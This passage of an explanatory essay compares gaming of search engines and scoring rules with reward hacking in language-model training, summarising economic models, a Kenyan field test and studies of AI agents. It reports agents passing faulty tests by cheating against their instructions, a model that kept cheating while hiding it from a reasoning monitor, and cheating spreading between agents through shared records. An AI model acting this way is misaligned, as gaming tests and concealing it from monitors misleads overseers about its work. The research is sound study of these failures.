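The researchers' example is a school that notices that children with more books at home do better. Suppose the school wants to admit students whose homes have at least 51 books, each extra book costs 0.05, and a family will spend less than 2 to get in. If the school publishes a cutoff of 51, a family with only 12 books can reach it by buying 39 more for 1.95. If the school publishes a cutoff of 90 instead, a family with 51 books can still reach it for 1.95, but a family with 50 would have to spend 2 and doesn't. The school now admits exactly the students it wanted, but families with 51 to 89 books had to buy more just to qualify.

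Jury could set the right cutoff because it knew what a book costs. When costs have this simple form, Hardt and colleagues showed that an algorithm can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule from examples. With arbitrary costs, even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally optimal rule is hard. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even with rough cost estimates and little gaming.

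This model fits search better than training. Google wants to find pages that are already good, as Jury wants to find deserving applicants, so both would prefer that nobody reacted to the rule. A reward designer wants the policy to react to the reward, as long as its answers really improve.

### Substance or padding

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) distinguishes useful reactions from gaming. In the paper's model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. Each activity raises one or more features, and the evaluator sees only the features.

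They give the example of a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. The same numbers work for a writer whose answers earn points for coverage (how many relevant points they mention) and support (how well they seem to back those points up):

| One unit of effort spent on | Coverage | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | +2 | +2 |
| Padding | +3 | 0 |
| Fake citations | 0 | +3 |

If coverage has weight a and support has weight b, a unit of substance earns 2a + 2b, a unit of padding earns 3a, and a unit of fake citations earns 3b. Padding earns the most when a is more than twice b, and fake citations earn the most when b is more than twice a. In between, the writer earns the most by putting all effort into substance, even though it is a slower way to raise either feature alone.

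If the weights are 0.7 for coverage and 0.3 for support, padding earns 2.1 per unit and substance earns 2.0, so the writer pads. An engineer can solve the problem by changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, because padding then earns 1.8 and substance still earns 2.0.

But suppose padding and fake citations become easier, and a unit of either now adds 5. The writer can replace one unit of substance with 0.4 units of padding and 0.4 units of fake citations. Both features stay the same, and the writer has 0.2 units of effort left to raise them further, so no choice of weights can make substance the best option.

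Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, in general, an evaluator can get an agent to put all its effort into one activity exactly when no swap of this kind saves effort. They also proved that if any scoring rule in which higher feature values never lower the score can do this, a weighted sum can too.

An engineer can therefore fix some exploits by changing a weight. Others need a new feature or a better detector, and combining the old features in a more complicated way won't help. Content farms were probably the second kind, since Google had to find new features before it could launch Panda. The theorem assumes that the score never falls when a feature rises, so it doesn't cover one useful tool, a penalty on length.

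The model also predicts more gaming when honest work is harder, because each unit of honest effort then earns less. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models on text-based games in which software can detect cheating. Most of the models cheated more as the games got harder.

### What the reward leaves out

Some things that people value don't raise any reward feature. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies a 1991 economic result by Holmström and Milgrom to this problem. They showed that workers shift their effort toward the tasks their employer can measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked how much damage these omissions can do if the optimization never stops.

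In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and the reward includes only some of them. One example is a system that recommends content. People value its ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the reward counts only the first two, and the system starts with low values for those and high values for the others:

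| | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises at first, then falls below its starting level while the reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall when they trained policies on reward models.

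The loss stops at 14.1 here because negative values would use up resources too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases in which the true value can fall without limit, whatever the optimization method and whichever attributes the reward omits. It assumes that:

- People always want more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources.
- A large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than people would accept.
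- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.
- The optimization continues until the reward is as high as it can go.

The last assumption is the least realistic for a language model, because engineers eventually stop training and usually limit how far the policy can move. The attributes of an answer may also compete less than those in the theorem. An answer can become more complete without becoming less accurate, although the two diverged in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment. The theorem is better evidence about the danger of very long training than about any particular run.

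A reward can also fail without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a reward function that gives a large reward for reaching the goal and a small one for a useful step on the way. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a long time in a state with little reward, so it gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step forever.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to keep the omitted attributes at their original values, so that any increase in the reward is a real gain. This is difficult when the designer doesn't know what the reward omits. A KL penalty is a crude substitute because it limits every kind of change to the policy.

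The other remedy is to keep revising the reward so that it covers the attributes where a little more would help people most. In the example, rewarding ad revenue and engagement is right until all four attributes reach 5, and then the system should stop. This remedy works only if the optimizer doesn't destroy value for no reason and moves slowly enough for people to keep up. Google can't control how quickly spammers move, but a reward designer can pause training after any step.

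### A field test in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field test of a scoring rule that anticipates gaming. Some lenders in Kenya use records of phone use to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers have learned to change their habits to qualify for more. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their calls, texts and other activity. In some weeks, the app offered them up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed from this activity that they had, for example, a high income.

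The researchers first measured how costly each behavior was to fake. They paid randomly chosen participants for single behaviors, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent, and recorded how much each behavior changed. Their model is:

change in behavior = weight / cost of faking

The cost was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.591 for making a call, about 17 times as much. The standard rule for spotting high earners deducted 0.395 cents per text sent, so the model predicts that people who know the rule will send about 11 fewer texts a week. The researchers' robust rule used the weights that would be most accurate after people had reacted. It deducted 0.107 cents per text, which should reduce the change to about 3 texts a week. The weight on calls, which are harder to fake, fell only from 0.625 to 0.542 cents.

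They then compared the two rules on three targets: income, intelligence and overall phone activity. These are the average errors in dollars:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Participants knew only the target | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Participants also saw the formula | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When the robust rule was published, its error was only 8% higher than the secret standard rule's. The updated analysis in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) estimates these increases at 23% and 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The robust rule therefore probably helped, but by how much is uncertain.

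Keeping the rule secret also helped. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts than other people. Participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, and both changes made them look less like high earners. Those who saw the formula made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. These averages are very noisy, with standard errors about as large as the changes.

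The experiment involved small sums and simple rules. Each rule used at most three behaviors, and even without gaming, such a rule explained only about 2% of the variation in income. The method also requires measuring costs, which took months of experiments, though a survey may sometimes be enough. According to the appendix to the 2026 version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a rule based on costs from a survey would achieve about 80% of the robust rule's predicted improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

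A reward designer could borrow the idea by training a small policy on each criterion, seeing which criteria the policies learn to fake most easily, and lowering their weights before the main run.

### Site owners and policies compared

The models and the Kenya experiment depend on what a change costs, how much feedback the agent gets and whether it knows the rule. Policies differ from site owners on all three, and in some other ways that matter too:

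| | Site owner | Policy in training | Compared with search, training is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a change | Money and work | None, apart from a KL penalty | Riskier, unless the penalty is strong |
| Feedback | Slow and hard to interpret | A score for every answer | Riskier |
| Keeping the rule secret | Slows gaming | Makes little difference | Riskier |
| Competition | Many rivals, some of them honest | One learner | Mostly riskier |
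| Undoing what the agent has learned | Impossible | Easy, from a saved copy | Safer |
| Inspection | Owners can hide things from crawlers | The designer can keep every answer | Safer |

Unlike a site owner, who has to pay for a link farm, a policy can pad its answers for free. The closest equivalent to that expense in training is the KL penalty. If the penalty's coefficient β is 0.1 and a trick raises the reward by 0.5, ideal training multiplies the trick's odds by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. A trick that the starting model used in 1% of its answers will then appear in about 60% of them, but one that it used once in a million answers will appear in only about one in 7,000. To reach half of all answers, the rarer trick would have to raise the reward by about 1.4.

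So the penalty works somewhat like Contestant's cost, but it depends on how unusual an answer was for the starting model, not on whether the answer is good. It gives little protection against padding, which language models already produce, and it holds back good answers that the starting model rarely wrote. This may be one reason the policies in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments mostly produced more of the mistakes the judges were already missing.

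**Feedback and secrecy.** A site owner's experiments are slow and hard to interpret, but a policy that writes 16 answers to each of 12,500 prompts gets 200,000 scores in one pass through the data, all from the same reward. The training algorithm uses these scores to adjust the policy, so nobody has to work out which feature raised the score.

Hiding the formula therefore protects much less than it did in Kenya, where people got one payment a week and had to guess what had earned it. The policy never receives the formula anyway. A designer can still benefit from keeping a second measure of quality out of training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel of three judges, because the policy gets no feedback from it.

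Secrecy may also matter before reinforcement learning begins. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave some models facts about a coding environment in an earlier stage of training. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then brought out and strengthened reward hacking. If a company publishes the details of its tests, a later model may learn them from its training data.

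When Google demotes a spam page, it can usually show an honest page that a competing site has already published. A reward designer has only the answers that the policy writes. If 1% of the policy's answers are still concise, a group of 16 answers contains at least one concise answer about 15% of the time. At 0.1%, that falls to less than 2% of the time. In the other groups, there is no concise answer to score highly, even if the reward has been perfectly repaired.

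Dealing with only one learner also has an advantage, because a designer can study a single policy closely. Google's repairs have to work against thousands of site owners who try different things.

During training, engineers regularly save copies of the policy, called checkpoints. If they discover that a policy has learned to pad its answers, they can go back to a checkpoint from before the padding started, fix the reward and resume training. The earlier policy still produces concise answers, so the corrected reward can reinforce them. Google can lower a spammer's ranking but can't make the spammer forget how to build a link farm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version even after release, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users.

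A designer can also store every answer and read any of them. A website can mislead Google's crawler by cloaking, which means showing it a different page from the one users see, but a judge sees exactly what the policy wrote. No one can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so in practice other models do most of this checking.

Inspection can also stop working if the designer rewards the policy for passing it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward and trained the model heavily, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

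The differences in the table's two safer rows help only after someone notices a problem, while those in the riskier rows apply from the first training step. A designer who often checks the policy against an independent measure is probably better placed than Google, but one who watches only the reward may be worse off, because the policy can find an exploit faster than a spammer.

### Does cheating spread between AI agents?

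SEO tactics spread because site owners copy pages that rank well. In training, a policy normally learns from its own answers, so it has nobody to copy. But after training, companies often run many agents that can see each other's work. Vaid tested whether cheating spreads among them, in 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular test inputs and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete honestly. An agent could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model.

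Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Other agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which was marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of those who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In the first experiment, they took the idea from their teammate but wrote their own code. The students in Raifer and colleagues' ranking competition also learned from seeing which pages had won.

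In one experiment, rejecting cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. When Google demotes a spam page, fewer people see it, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where agents could still learn from it how to pass the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents gave warnings, the final share was only 12%.

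So the spread of SEO tactics does have a counterpart among AI agents, but the results have several limits:

- Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating did start by itself in some teams, where a third of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any code to copy.
- Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.
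- The effect often faded on a new problem. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Agents who continued in the same conversation with an empty record did cheat more if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier, 70% compared with 32%. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

The first-round cheating came mostly from one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 44% cheated, though they had no example to follow. Without it, only 6% of agents with an empty record cheated. Keeping the scoring rule secret can therefore matter for a finished model that reads its instructions, even though it does little during training.

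None of this changed the models' parameters. An operator can probably stop much of the spread by removing cheats from the shared record or starting new conversations, which is even easier than restoring a checkpoint. That would not be enough if a company trained its next model on the accepted work. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat in the training data would have a lasting effect.

Hu and colleagues studied a case closer to training. They used reinforcement learning to bring out reward hacking in one agent, then let it work with others. The hacking spread even from small open models to stronger closed ones. Systems that assign tasks to whichever agent seems best could also send more work to the agents that cheated, much as a search engine sends more visitors to a page whose owner has gamed its ranking.
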